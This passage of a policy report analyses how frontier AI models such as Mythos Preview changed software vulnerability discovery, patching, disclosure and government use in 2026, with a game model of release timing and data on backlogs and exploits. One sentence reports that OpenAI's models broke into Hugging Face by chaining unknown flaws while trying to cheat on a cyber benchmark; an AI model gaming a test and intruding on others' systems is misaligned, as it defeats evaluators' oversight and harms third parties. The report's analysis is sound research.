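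The better reason for the wait is that Anthropic could not reliably tell defenders from attackers. It said in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. Anthropic avoided that problem by admitting only a few well-known organisations, but this excluded many honest defenders it could not quickly check.

### A model of the release decision

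Landolt and colleagues use a game between an AI lab, a defender and an attacker to try to work out how far ahead of everyone else a developer should give defenders a new model. The game runs for up to 48 weeks.

1. The lab chooses a window of W weeks in which only the defender has the new model. If W is 0, both sides get it immediately. The lab can also withhold it from both.
2. The defender starts with the new model, while the attacker uses the previous one until week W.
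3. Every week, each side tries its next step towards a patch or an exploit for one flaw. Once the patch ships, the attacker can also work backwards from it.
4. An attacker with a working exploit can use it every week. Each use does damage equal to the share of machines without the patch. That share falls by about 11 percentage points a week once the patch ships, and reaches zero after nine weeks.
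5. The lab's payoff is the defender's welfare, which falls with every attack, minus 0.05 for each week the lab withholds the model.

Landolt and colleagues work backwards from the last week to find the best strategy for each side. They do this for every possible window, then pick the window that gives the lab the highest payoff.

The estimated weekly chances of success show why giving both sides the same model helps the defender so little. The table gives the average wait for a single flaw, calculated from those chances and ignoring any exploit the attacker builds from a patch.

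| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |
| Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 6.1 weeks |

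Moving both sides from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview speeds up the defender by three weeks but the attacker by more than four and a half weeks. The largest improvement is in writing exploits, which only the attacker needs to do. A better model also doesn't make users install patches sooner in this game.

In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview makes attacks about a quarter more frequent but barely changes the defender's welfare, which goes from −13.79 to −13.22. If only the defender gets Mythos Preview and the attacker stays on Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare is −9.47, a loss about 28% smaller than when both sides have Mythos Preview.

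For Mythos Preview and two flaws, the best window for defender-first access is 24 weeks. It improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 compared with immediate release. Withholding the model for that long subtracts 1.2 (24 × 0.05) from the lab's payoff, which is still 2.28 higher than under immediate release.

To see how much this depends on the estimates, Landolt and colleagues randomly varied the chances of success and solved the game again 150 times for each of four releases, using only one flaw.

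| New model | Previous model | Early access was best in | Median best window | Average reduction in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | GPT-4o | 87% of draws | 25 weeks | 41% |
| Opus 4.5 | o4-mini | 85% | 19 weeks | 32% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 80% | 11 weeks | 14% |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 95% | 12 weeks | 23% |

### How much the result depends on the assumptions

Early access usually wins in the game, which is unsurprising because the game assumes that the defender can use the new model immediately and the attacker can't. A longer window can therefore hardly hurt the defender, and the only argument against it is the lab's loss from the delay. The game is more informative about how long the window should be, but its results vary a lot. For Mythos Preview, the best window doubles from 12 weeks to 24 when the number of flaws rises from one to two. The game can handle at most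 three flaws, while real defenders had thousands to deal with.

The cost of delay is also an assumption, because there is no public data to base it on. Landolt and colleagues chose 0.05 from a range in which neither immediate release nor the longest possible window is best. For Mythos Preview, some early access remained best at every cost they examined, but the best length of the window changed. They say their results support a strategy, not a precise number of days.

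The draws probably understate the uncertainty about the models' skills. The five simulated experts behind the estimates all ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They are likely to share blind spots, so the differences between their answers may be much smaller than their errors. The draws also vary each chance separately, so they would rarely show what happens if the panel has overrated every attack skill at once.

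Two other simplifications partly offset each other. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which makes defence too easy. The attacker has no costs and cares only about doing damage, so attacks happen too often.

The least realistic assumption is that attackers can get a better model only from this one lab, and only after its release. A real attacker might use another company's model, steal access or hire skilled people. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. If attackers get an equal model 12 weeks into a 24-week window, the defender has no lead for the remaining 12 weeks, but the lab still loses 0.6 over that time. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to later work.

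Z.ai's two-week delay would correspond to a window of W = 2. The defender in the game needs at least four weeks to find a flaw and to write, test and ship a patch, so it couldn't finish a single repair before attackers had the model. Real defenders can sometimes move faster than one step a week, but Anthropic reported that writing a patch alone took two weeks on average.

The game also has only one defender, who always gets the new model first, so it does not justify excluding other defenders, as Anthropic did with most of them for 26 weeks. While attackers still have the old model, excluded defenders are no worse off than before, and they benefit from members' patches. They are much worse off if attackers get an equally capable model before they do. By the estimates above, an attacker with Mythos Preview would have an exploit six weeks before a defender with Opus 4.6 ships a patch, about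 twice the attacker's lead when both have Mythos Preview.

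## Whether the head start worked: flaws found, fixed and exploited

Project Glasswing's first members had a six-month head start on most other defenders. There is good evidence that they found many more flaws than before. The evidence on fixing them is mixed, and there is very little on whether the fixes were installed.

### Anthropic's open-source scan

On 22 May, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Outsiders couldn't check that total because most of the flaws were still secret. Anthropic gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects.

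| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Flaws | Why the number fell |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the model | 23,019 | |
| High or critical in the model's own rating | 6,202 | The model rated the rest medium or low |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 4,450 were still waiting for a check |
| Real | 1,587 | 165 were false alarms |
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | Reviewers gave 493 a lower rating |
| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 | Another 827 were waiting for Anthropic to report them |
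| Patched | 75 | 455 had no known patch |

Of the 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 were sorted as serious. The next figure is lower because checking was unfinished. The six outside security firms that did most of the checking had got through 28% of the serious flaws.

Reviewers found that 90.6% of the flaws they checked were real. By comparison, fewer than 5% of the reports that Stenberg's cURL project received in 2025 described real security problems. The model was less good at judging severity, and reviewers downgraded 31% of the real flaws to medium or low. In April, Anthropic had reported exact agreement on severity in 89% of 198 cases, so that early sample was too favourable. If the unchecked flaws are like the checked ones, the scan found nearly 3,900 real flaws of high or critical severity.

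Of the 530 reported flaws, 175 went to maintainers who had asked for reports without waiting for a check, so these had only the model's own rating. The 530 are therefore not simply a subset of the 1,094 confirmed flaws.

Maintainers had patched just 14% of the 530 reported flaws. Anthropic gave three reasons: it was still early in the 90-day disclosure window, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. If the early date had been the main reason, maintainers should have patched most of those flaws by the autumn.

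### The backlog by November

Anthropic's dashboard (2026), updated on 2 November, lists 5,087 reports and 629 patches. Those totals cover every severity and all Claude models, so they are not comparable with the figure of 75 out of 530. The Decoder and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) give the May totals for all severities.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
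|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 (91%) | 3,635 (71%) |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of reports without a patch tripled, even though the share with one doubled. Over those 164 days, about 21 reports were added a day, but only about three patches. Even if all 629 patches had gone to reports made by 22 May, 61% of those early reports would still have been open in November, long after their 90 days had passed.

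The true backlog is probably smaller. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reports duplicated one another. The November totals leave these duplicates out, but the May totals may include them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, so some are false alarms. Anthropic may also have missed some unannounced patches. Still, maintainers had responded to a smaller share of the reports than in May, which fits the explanation that they were overloaded.

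### Firefox and the large software companies

Mozilla kept up much better, probably because it has its own engineers to maintain Firefox. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had found 22 a few months earlier, but nobody held the amount of searching constant, so these counts don't show that Mythos Preview is 12 times better at finding flaws.

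Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that companies use to scan their own code, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They used Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code instead of relying on volunteers.

Public records show a similar surge among large organisations. Epoch AI (2026) counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 of them published each month. The highest monthly total before Mythos Preview was announced was about 490. The total rose to about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Vendors usually publish a flaw together with its patch, so this is also a rough count of repairs. As with Epoch AI's spring count, more searching may explain part of the rise.

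### Firms with access and firms without it

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) tried to isolate the effect of access to Mythos Preview by comparing 13 firms that had it with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms had barred from all its models since September 2025. The 13 were Anthropic, the launch partners, and IBM, which joined in May.

Mosk counted the flaws published in each firm's products from October 2025 to September 2026, then calculated how much faster the count grew at firms with access than at firms without it. If the counts would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups, the difference is the effect of access. The calculation removes permanent differences between the groups, such as their size.

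By this method, access raised disclosures by about 119%, or 36 more per firm each month. High-impact flaws rose most, to about two and a half times their previous level, so trivial flaws don't explain the increase. The median time between reserving an identifier for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests the firms weren't just clearing out old reports.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison.

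| Comparison | Estimated rise in disclosures |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | 119% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name | About 90% |
| All 267, with a separate effect for everything since February 2026 | 63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | 40% |
| All 267, as if access had begun a year earlier | None |

February matters because Anthropic released Opus 4.6 that month, and Chinese firms couldn't use that model either. Part of the 119% therefore predates the launch of Project Glasswing. But the launch partners were already using Opus 4.6's successor, Mythos Preview, in March, so the effect measured for Opus 4.6 in this test probably includes some of Mythos Preview's.

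The comparison with large non-Chinese firms such as Intel and SAP seems the fairest, because they could use the same public models as the 13 and did not publish under Chinese rules. It is also one of the least certain, because it covers only two months after the launch and its result is on the edge of statistical significance. Mosk ended the comparison in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June. Oracle, for example, went from about 28 published flaws a month to about 719 over the summer.

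Chinese firms are a less natural match. Before the launch, the average Chinese firm had fewer than one published flaw a month, compared with 29 for the average firm with access. China's 48-hour reporting rule dates from 2021, so it would distort the result only if the government had tightened its policy around the launch. Mosk found no sign of this. After the launch, Chinese vendors published 62 of their own flaws a month, up from 46. But flaws that the authorities kept out of every database would not appear in any public data.

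It is also unclear how much of the increase came from Mythos Preview, because outsiders found many of the flaws. Credited finds by the firms' own teams rose from about four a month per firm to 32, as one would expect if the model was helping them. But reports by outsiders accounted for more of the increase, rising from 18 to 54. Most outsiders had no access to Mythos Preview, though some worked for other members. Much of the growth came from people with no credited finds in 2024, who may well have been using public AI models. Some of the 119% increase is therefore probably due to the general spread of AI bug-hunting, which happened to reach the most popular software first.

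### Repairs and displaced researchers

The extra disclosures did not slow the repairs that Mosk could observe. He used records from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors and notes the date. Relative to other vendors, the firms with access fixed these flaws about as quickly as before, and a slowdown of more than about 13% is unlikely. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to package fixes for their users.

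Both measures count only flaws that a vendor had fixed and published, so they miss any that were still being processed. The extra disclosures at the 13 firms come to about 470 a month, whereas Anthropic's partners said they had found over 10,000 serious flaws in their first month. The two groups aren't identical, but a gap that large suggests that many flaws had not yet been fixed and published.

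Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers, who often earn a bounty for each valid report. He estimated that after the launch, someone who had worked only on the 13 firms' code in 2024 would report 57% fewer flaws in that code than a researcher who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese code. Researchers were no more likely to stop work. Mosk concludes that competition from the firms' own AI searches pushed researchers towards code the model had not searched, which would spread some of the benefit to firms without access to the model.

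This effect is small in absolute terms, amounting to about one fewer flaw every two years for each of the 981 researchers who had mostly worked on the 13 firms' code. Part of the decline may also continue a drift that began in 2025. As these researchers moved away, newcomers sent the same firms far more reports than before.

### Were fewer flaws exploited?

The share of flaws that attackers exploited fell by about two-thirds on two of Mosk's measures. Relative to Chinese firms, the share exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, the share exploited within three months fell by 1.2 points, from 1.9%. But the number of exploited flaws stayed at about 6.5 a month after the launch.

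A share can fall because the total grows. If 6.5 flaws a month are 1.9% of the total, the total is about 340. Mosk says disclosures rose by two-thirds or more. A two-thirds rise would bring the total to about 570, and 6.5 is 1.1% of that. The larger total therefore accounts for roughly 0.75 percentage points of the fall, or about three-fifths of it. If disclosures doubled, it accounts for about three-quarters.

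A fall in the number of exploited flaws, relative to the comparison firms, would have to explain the rest. Mosk estimates that the number fell by about a third, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of more than a third. He attributes the lower share to the larger total, and calls the decline in exploited flaws suggestive.

The share of flaws that count as exploited also depends on how they are found. A vendor often learns of a zero-day because somebody has detected an attack, so that flaw counts as exploited from the start. Models that find flaws by reading code can add many with no detected attack, which lowers the exploited share even if attackers do as much damage as before.

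The unchanged number is still mildly good news. The extra flaws looked as dangerous as earlier ones by a standard forecast of exploitation, yet there is no sign that attackers used them in the first three months. It is too early to tell whether the firms removed flaws that attackers would otherwise have found. Attackers had largely developed that summer's zero-days before April, so any reduction in zero-day attacks should appear later.

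The count also stops with flaws published in May, so it misses most of what happened that summer. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cyber benchmark. According to Epoch AI, they chained at least three previously unknown flaws. Aspen Digital reports that in May, Google prevented an attack that relied on a zero-day exploit, which Google believed the attacker had developed with AI.

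Mosk also had no data on whether users installed the patches, which is a serious gap.

### The race that a patch starts

Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, so each release starts a race between them and the users who haven't installed it yet. Publishing twice as many patches starts twice as many races.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how fast Anthropic's models could build the exploits. Each model was given 18 recent patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the flaws and wrote working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model at the time, produced two.

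A separate test measured reliability by giving each model 50 tries at triggering each flaw. Mythos Preview triggered seven of the 18 flaws on every try, while Opus 4.8 did so for only one.

Xiao and colleagues also tested 21 patches for the Windows kernel, for which the models had no source code. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws and wrote exploits for eight, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit. The slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*. No other model produced a full exploit.

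These tests were easier than real attacks. The Firefox exploits ran against only the browser's JavaScript engine, and the Windows ones only help an attacker who can already run programs on the computer. A real attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Anthropic ran the tests itself, with its models' safeguards switched off.

Even so, users install patches far more slowly than Mythos Preview can exploit the flaws they fix. Firefox is close to the best case because it updates itself automatically. But for the patches in the study, a median of 19 days passed between the fix appearing in Mozilla's public source code and the release that contained it, so anyone could study the fix before ordinary users could install it. Mozilla has since moved its small releases from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

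Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a customer's devices and doesn't force a restart until day 11. That is still much faster than the 43-day median that Verizon reports for organisations.

Attackers outside Project Glasswing did not have Mythos Preview, so the project's members could release patches during the head start with less risk that someone would quickly exploit the flaws being fixed. That protection ends when attackers get an equally capable model, so patches released late in the head start protected few users before it ended.

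### Has discovery outrun repair?

Anthropic and Aspen Digital both argue that the main limit on software security has shifted from finding flaws to how fast people can check reports, write patches and install them. Anthropic's growing backlog supports this, as do maintainers' requests that it slow down. If the argument is right, more scanning will do little to make software safer until repair speeds up, and the stock of known but unfixed flaws will keep growing.

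One reply is that organisations with paid engineers have kept up so far. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws, Claude Security's customers patched theirs within weeks, and Mosk found no slowdown at the large vendors. The two positions partly concern different software. Repair seems to work well where the code's owner has staff and money, at least for flaws that become public, and badly where volunteers do the work. But large companies build volunteer-run libraries into their own products, so delays in fixing those libraries affect them too.

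Another reply is that most flaws never matter. By late October 2026, attackers had exploited only 2.4% of the flaws publicly recorded in the 13 firms' products between January 2024 and March 2026. For most other firms the share was about 1.5%. A backlog of 4,458 reports is much less alarming if maintainers can pick out the hundred or so that attackers would use. According to Aspen Digital, a 2026 directive from CISA, the US cyber agency, takes a similar approach. It ranks flaws by how exposed the affected system is, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they could automate the exploit, and how much harm it would do.

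This works only if somebody can predict which flaws attackers will use, and existing predictions assume human attackers. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Xiao and colleagues' test as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and wrote a full exploit for one Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely", its lowest category. Defenders who use such ratings to decide which patches can wait may leave open flaws that attackers could exploit with AI.

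## Who holds the undisclosed flaws that AI finds

Until a maintainer fixes a flaw, the company whose model found it has the details on file. The private collection that Ablon and Bogart studied held 207 exploits from 14 years of work. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported more than 4,000 flaws that, as far as it could tell, were still unpatched. It had not yet reported many others. Most of these flaws are worth less to an attacker than a finished exploit, and Anthropic wants them fixed, but a thief, an employee or a government might want to use them.

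### What is in the files

Anthropic says its record of a finding includes the location of the mistake, a technical explanation and the steps to reproduce it. The company may also have a working exploit, or a draft patch that would show a thief the faulty line. Mythos Preview, for example, wrote an exploit for a flaw it found in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices. The exploit forges security certificates, so until wolfSSL released a patch, a thief could have used it to set up a fake bank website that looked legitimate.

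The number of flaws waiting for a first report is uncertain, but it is probably closer to 2,000 than to 4,000. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by 2 November, and Anthropic had reported 1,862 of them. That leaves at most 4,147, and some of those are duplicates or were already known. The lower estimate comes from Anthropic's public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report, which has 7,349 entries, 2,262 more than the number of reports. Anthropic attributes the delay to limited capacity.

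### Three disclosure policies

Anthropic set out its rules in March 2026 in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. Anthropic labels reports that came from AI, suggests a patch where it can, and usually accepts the maintainer's view of how serious a flaw is. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 30 days, Anthropic reports the flaw to an outside coordinator. It also promises to try to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large number of reports.

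Under the policy, Anthropic aims to send the first report as soon as possible but has no deadline. Agreeing on a slower pace therefore helps maintainers but leaves Anthropic holding undisclosed flaws for longer. Anthropic also said a human researcher would generally confirm each finding before it sent a report. But it sent 63% of its reports without the usual outside check, some because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

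OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) leaves the company more discretion. A security engineer reviews every report, and OpenAI normally publishes only with the vendor's consent. It makes exceptions if, for example, the vendor is slow to act or attackers are already using the flaw.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google's Project Zero and Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to release a patch | 90 days, or 14 more if the maintainer is making progress | No fixed limit | 90 days, or 14 more if a patch is close |
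| If attackers already use the flaw | 7 days for critical flaws, or 14 on request | May publish | 7 days |
| Wait between patch and full details | About 45 days | No fixed wait | 30 days |
| What the public learns first | A hash that hides the product | Normally nothing | The vendor, the product and the deadline |

Google began the early notices in the last row as a trial in July 2025. Willis explains that Google names the affected product about a week after reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw. The notice puts pressure on the vendor and warns companies that build the product into their own. Attackers also learn that the product contains at least one serious flaw, which is more useful to them when they have a model that can search the product's code cheaply.

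### What the public ledgers prove

Anthropic computes each hash from the full record of a finding, so it can't later rewrite its account of what it knew. It reveals the project and type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends.

The ledger is weaker evidence of when Anthropic knew. The dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or published the hash, so an outsider needs a saved copy of the ledger to be sure of the timing. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing the flaw, the public sees only the hash and the date, and can't tell whether the entry was a harmless duplicate or a real flaw that the company decided to keep secret. There is no sign that Anthropic has hidden a flaw this way, but outsiders couldn't rule it out from the ledger.

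Z.ai opened its own ledger on 14 August. Four days later, the ledger listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the Italian IT firm noze. Z.ai had published details of only 53. Axios relays Z.ai's claim that its GLM models found the flaws, but the ledger lists four outside organisations as the source of 2,106 of them, or 86%. The security company Clouditera submitted 1,364, and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities submitted another 537. noze concludes that the total describes a disclosure programme more than a model.

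It also means that several organisations besides Z.ai probably have the unpublished details. Under China's 48-hour rule, Chinese vendors would also have to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry once they learned of them.

### Theft, insiders and pressure

Anthropic accidentally leaked internal material twice before it announced Mythos Preview. A badly configured publishing system left about 3,000 internal files open to public search, including a draft announcement of the model, and a packaging error exposed the source code of its coding tool. According to TechSpot, Newton Cheng of Anthropic told reporters that these were human errors in publishing tools, not breaches of the company's security architecture.

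A more serious case followed in April. According to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, Bloomberg reported that an unauthorised group had gained access to Mythos through a contractor. The group might have been able to use the model to find flaws of its own, though access to the model does not give access to Anthropic's files.

No public report appears to describe the theft of unreported flaws from any of these AI companies. That is only mildly reassuring, since a Chinese group apparently had versions of some NSA tools three years before Symantec revealed that it did.

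Checking flaws also requires sharing them. Anthropic uses six outside security firms, and each report then goes to outside maintainers. OpenAI restricts who can read the mailing list it uses for disclosures. Glasswing members originally had to keep their findings inside the program. In May, Anthropic let them tell regulators, maintainers and the public, provided they followed responsible disclosure, according to Quartz (2026). The old rule limited the number of copies, but it could have prevented a member from warning another company with the same flaw.

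A government might also demand a company's files on these flaws. OpenAI says it may disclose a flaw when the law requires it, and may give details to CISA or similar agencies in other countries without the vendor's consent. Anthropic allows itself to depart from its normal disclosure timetable for "a compelling security-related reason", which is broad enough to cover an official request for delay. The US government is not known to have ordered an AI company to hand over a flaw or keep one secret.

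The government has ways to apply pressure. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on limits to surveillance and weapons work, and the government separately made the company suspend access to a model. Those disputes were about contracts and access, but a company under that kind of pressure may find it hard to refuse an informal request about a flaw.

Anthropic also sells businesses scans that find the kinds of flaws it has on file, so it gains if customers think the danger is great. It could also favour paying customers by warning them first. Its policy of sending maintainers free reports with suggested patches and its habit of deferring to them on severity limit this conflict of interest. OpenAI has a smaller conflict because its staff check whether OpenAI itself uses the faulty product. This check is sensible, but it lets the company protect itself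 while other users don't know about the flaw.

### How US agencies used Mythos Preview

The NSA was reportedly using the model in April despite the Pentagon's label (The CyberWire). In May, the Pentagon's top technology official said the department was using it to find and patch flaws across the government while hurrying to replace Anthropic's products (The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*).

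Testing also uncovered flaws in secret US government systems and software, and the government confirmed this in June, according to *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026). *What the Reported NSA Breach Reveals About the Growing Role of AI*, a blog post by the security vendor Xcitium, repeats claims that the model found several flaws in NSA systems extremely quickly, but notes that others dispute the story. These accounts don't establish how serious the flaws were, whether the NSA fixed them, or whether an outsider could have used them to break in, because an authorised tester may start with access that an attacker would first have to gain.

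If the flaws were in software that the government wrote for its own use, it had every reason to fix them and nobody else to tell. If they were in commercial products, companies and foreign governments probably had the same flaws in their systems. An agency would then have to choose between warning the vendor and keeping the flaws secret so that it could use them to get into the foreign systems.

Officials described all of these uses as defensive, but an agency that used the model to find flaws for its own attacks would keep quiet about it. On 5 June, President Trump ordered national security agencies to make the best models broadly available to their staff, so opportunities to do this will become more common.

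### Does the VEP cover flaws found by AI?

The 2017 VEP charter applies to a secret flaw if an agency has its details, however the flaw was found. The charter doesn't deal with AI models specifically, so the table applies this general rule to four cases.

| Who finds the flaw | Does the VEP apply? |
|---|---|
| An AI company that tells only the vendor | No, because no agency has the flaw |
| An AI company that also tells an agency | Probably, though an agency that simply passes the flaw to the vendor has little to review |
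| An agency using a company's model | Yes, unless it finds the flaw in ordinary security research and intends to disclose it promptly |
| A government contractor | Yes, once an agency has the details, but the contract may restrict disclosure |

The contractor case leaves the largest gap. An agency could pay a contractor to run a model, find a way into a target and deliver only the access, much as the FBI bought the use of an iPhone exploit without the details. The agency would know that an exploitable flaw existed but have no details of it to submit.

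An AI company can keep a flaw secret without any review. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* describes Project Glasswing as Anthropic's attempt to build a private-sector equities process. One of its guests, Ben Buchanan, wrote the 2017 paper on NOBUS and now advises Anthropic. The comparison to the VEP is fair in one respect, since Anthropic decides who learns about a flaw and when. But Anthropic's policy doesn't include the VEP's central option of keeping a flaw in order to use it.

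### The 2026 executive order and Gold Eagle

The order Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director 30 days to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. Participation is voluntary, and the clearinghouse would coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm any that are found and help distribute patches.

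The order doesn't mention the VEP or say whether an agency may exploit a flaw it learns about through the clearinghouse while the vendor is working on a patch. This matters because the NSA also breaks into foreign systems. The clearinghouse could give it the kind of early knowledge that China gets from its 48-hour rule, although American companies can decline to take part.

A second part of the order lets developers give the government their most capable cyber models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The NSA's director decides which models qualify. An agency could use that time to search popular software for flaws before the software's defenders have the model. The order calls for "appropriate" limits on how the government uses a model, but it doesn't specifically rule out searching for flaws to exploit.

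The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. A senior official told reporters that it would prevent several teams from wasting effort on the same flaws, and that government and industry engineers would work on repairs together (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). In August, CISA and the Treasury added software that screens reports and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify then enter CISA's existing disclosure system under its usual standards (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). That should get most of those reports to vendors, but it doesn't settle what else an agency may do with them.

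SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) pointed out that, at the launch, the administration hadn't said which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect the data. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that holding so much sensitive information in federal systems could attract attackers, and notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money to run the clearinghouse in 2027. Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had promised too much, but they expected Gold Eagle to help organisations decide what to patch first.

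### An agency with a better model than its rivals

Suppose an agency uses a model that no rival can match to find 400 flaws. Keeping them secret looks fairly safe while that lead lasts, because rivals would have to find them with weaker tools. But all 400 depend on the same lead, so they would lose that protection at about the same time.

In this invented example, the lead lasts 200 days. At Ablon and Bogart's rediscovery rate, the agency would lose only about 13 flaws in that time. Then a rival gets an equal model, searches the same software and finds half of the remaining flaws within a month. That is more than 190 flaws, about 15 times as many as the agency lost during the lead. The low rate during the lead would have been almost no help in predicting this loss, and the charter's yearly review would come five months too late to help.

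The number of flaws the rival would find is uncertain. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, advised other developers to treat any flaw found by a language model as already public, since someone else who asks a similar question will get a similar answer. This is a prudent rule for defenders, but it probably overstates how often a rival would find the same flaw. Mythos Preview's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, and a rival who did only fifty could easily miss the flaw. Two models may also have different strengths.

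Outsiders can't tell from the public ledgers whether two companies have found the same flaw until the companies reveal their findings. Anthropic hashes its own description of a flaw, so another company's record of the same flaw would produce a completely different hash.

Waiting until a rival catches up and then disclosing everything wouldn't work, because repairs take time. In the earlier head-start example, each flaw took 50 days to triage, patch and install, and maintainers could accept four a day, so reporting 400 flaws would take 100 days. To have them all fixed by day 200, when its lead ends, the agency must start reporting by day 50. It would also have to know in advance when the lead will end. Reporting could go faster if the flaws were spread over many projects, but those maintainers may already be overloaded with other people's reports.

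An agency could instead break into its targets early, install other means of access, and then disclose the flaws. A patch doesn't remove an intruder, so the agency would keep much of its access while still getting its own country's software repaired. But this encourages a rush of break-ins at the start of every lead, and publishing the flaws may prompt the victims to look for past intrusions.

The agency could lose the use of flaws it already holds, even if it discloses none of them. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos*, an opinion piece, predicts that companies using such models will find and patch flaws that intelligence services have relied on for years, and that the services will hurry to find replacements. It also claims that states already had exploits for some of the flaws Mythos Preview found. Outsiders can't check this, since no state is likely to admit it. But the general prediction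 is reasonable, so American spies could lose some of their access because of an American program to protect software.

### Shorter limits or an independent clearing house

Michael Daniel publicly defended the VEP after Heartbleed, but in *After the Flood* (2026) he argues that AI will find so many flaws that the government will need a different process for deciding which ones to keep for attacks.

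A shorter limit could require an agency to disclose an AI-found flaw after, for example, 90 days unless the board votes to renew its permission to keep it secret. The default would then favour repair, and the agency would lose fewer flaws at once when a rival caught up.

The main objection to a 90-day limit on how long agencies may keep flaws is that serious operations are slow. Sandworm spent 19 months preparing its first power cut in Ukraine, so the limit might rule out the operations that officials value most. It could also lead agencies to attack more often and with less care, unless the board restricts when they may use the flaws. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, an attacker whose exploit is about to expire should use it even when the stakes are low.

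The board would also have too much to do. If agencies submitted 2,000 flaws a year, it would have to rule on about eight every working day. The government could avoid this by setting rules for whole categories, such as immediate disclosure of any flaw in software that American hospitals use. Broad rules would sometimes require disclosing a flaw with unusual intelligence value, though an agency could ask for an exception.

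Private companies need a different solution, because a limit on agencies wouldn't affect the flaws that Anthropic holds. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large-scale security work. Such a body wouldn't sell scans or spy on anyone, so it would have fewer reasons to delay a report. It could also combine the findings of several companies and send maintainers one report on each flaw. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, expects other researchers to find many of the flaws in Anthropic's queue independently, and duplicate reports would waste a lot of maintainers' time.

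The body would need funding, and its host country could put pressure on it. China and the United States would be unlikely to trust the same one. The body would also hold more secret flaws than any single company, which would make it a better target for thieves.

The body could reduce the danger of theft by collecting hashes of short, standard descriptions instead of full reports. Two companies that found the same mistake in the same function would then submit the same hash, and the body could put them in touch without holding an exploit. But a description that short is easy to guess. An attacker who stole the hashes could compute a hash for each combination of function and common type of mistake in a program, see which ones matched the stolen hashes, and learn where to look for flaws.

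## How fast other models caught up, April to November 2026

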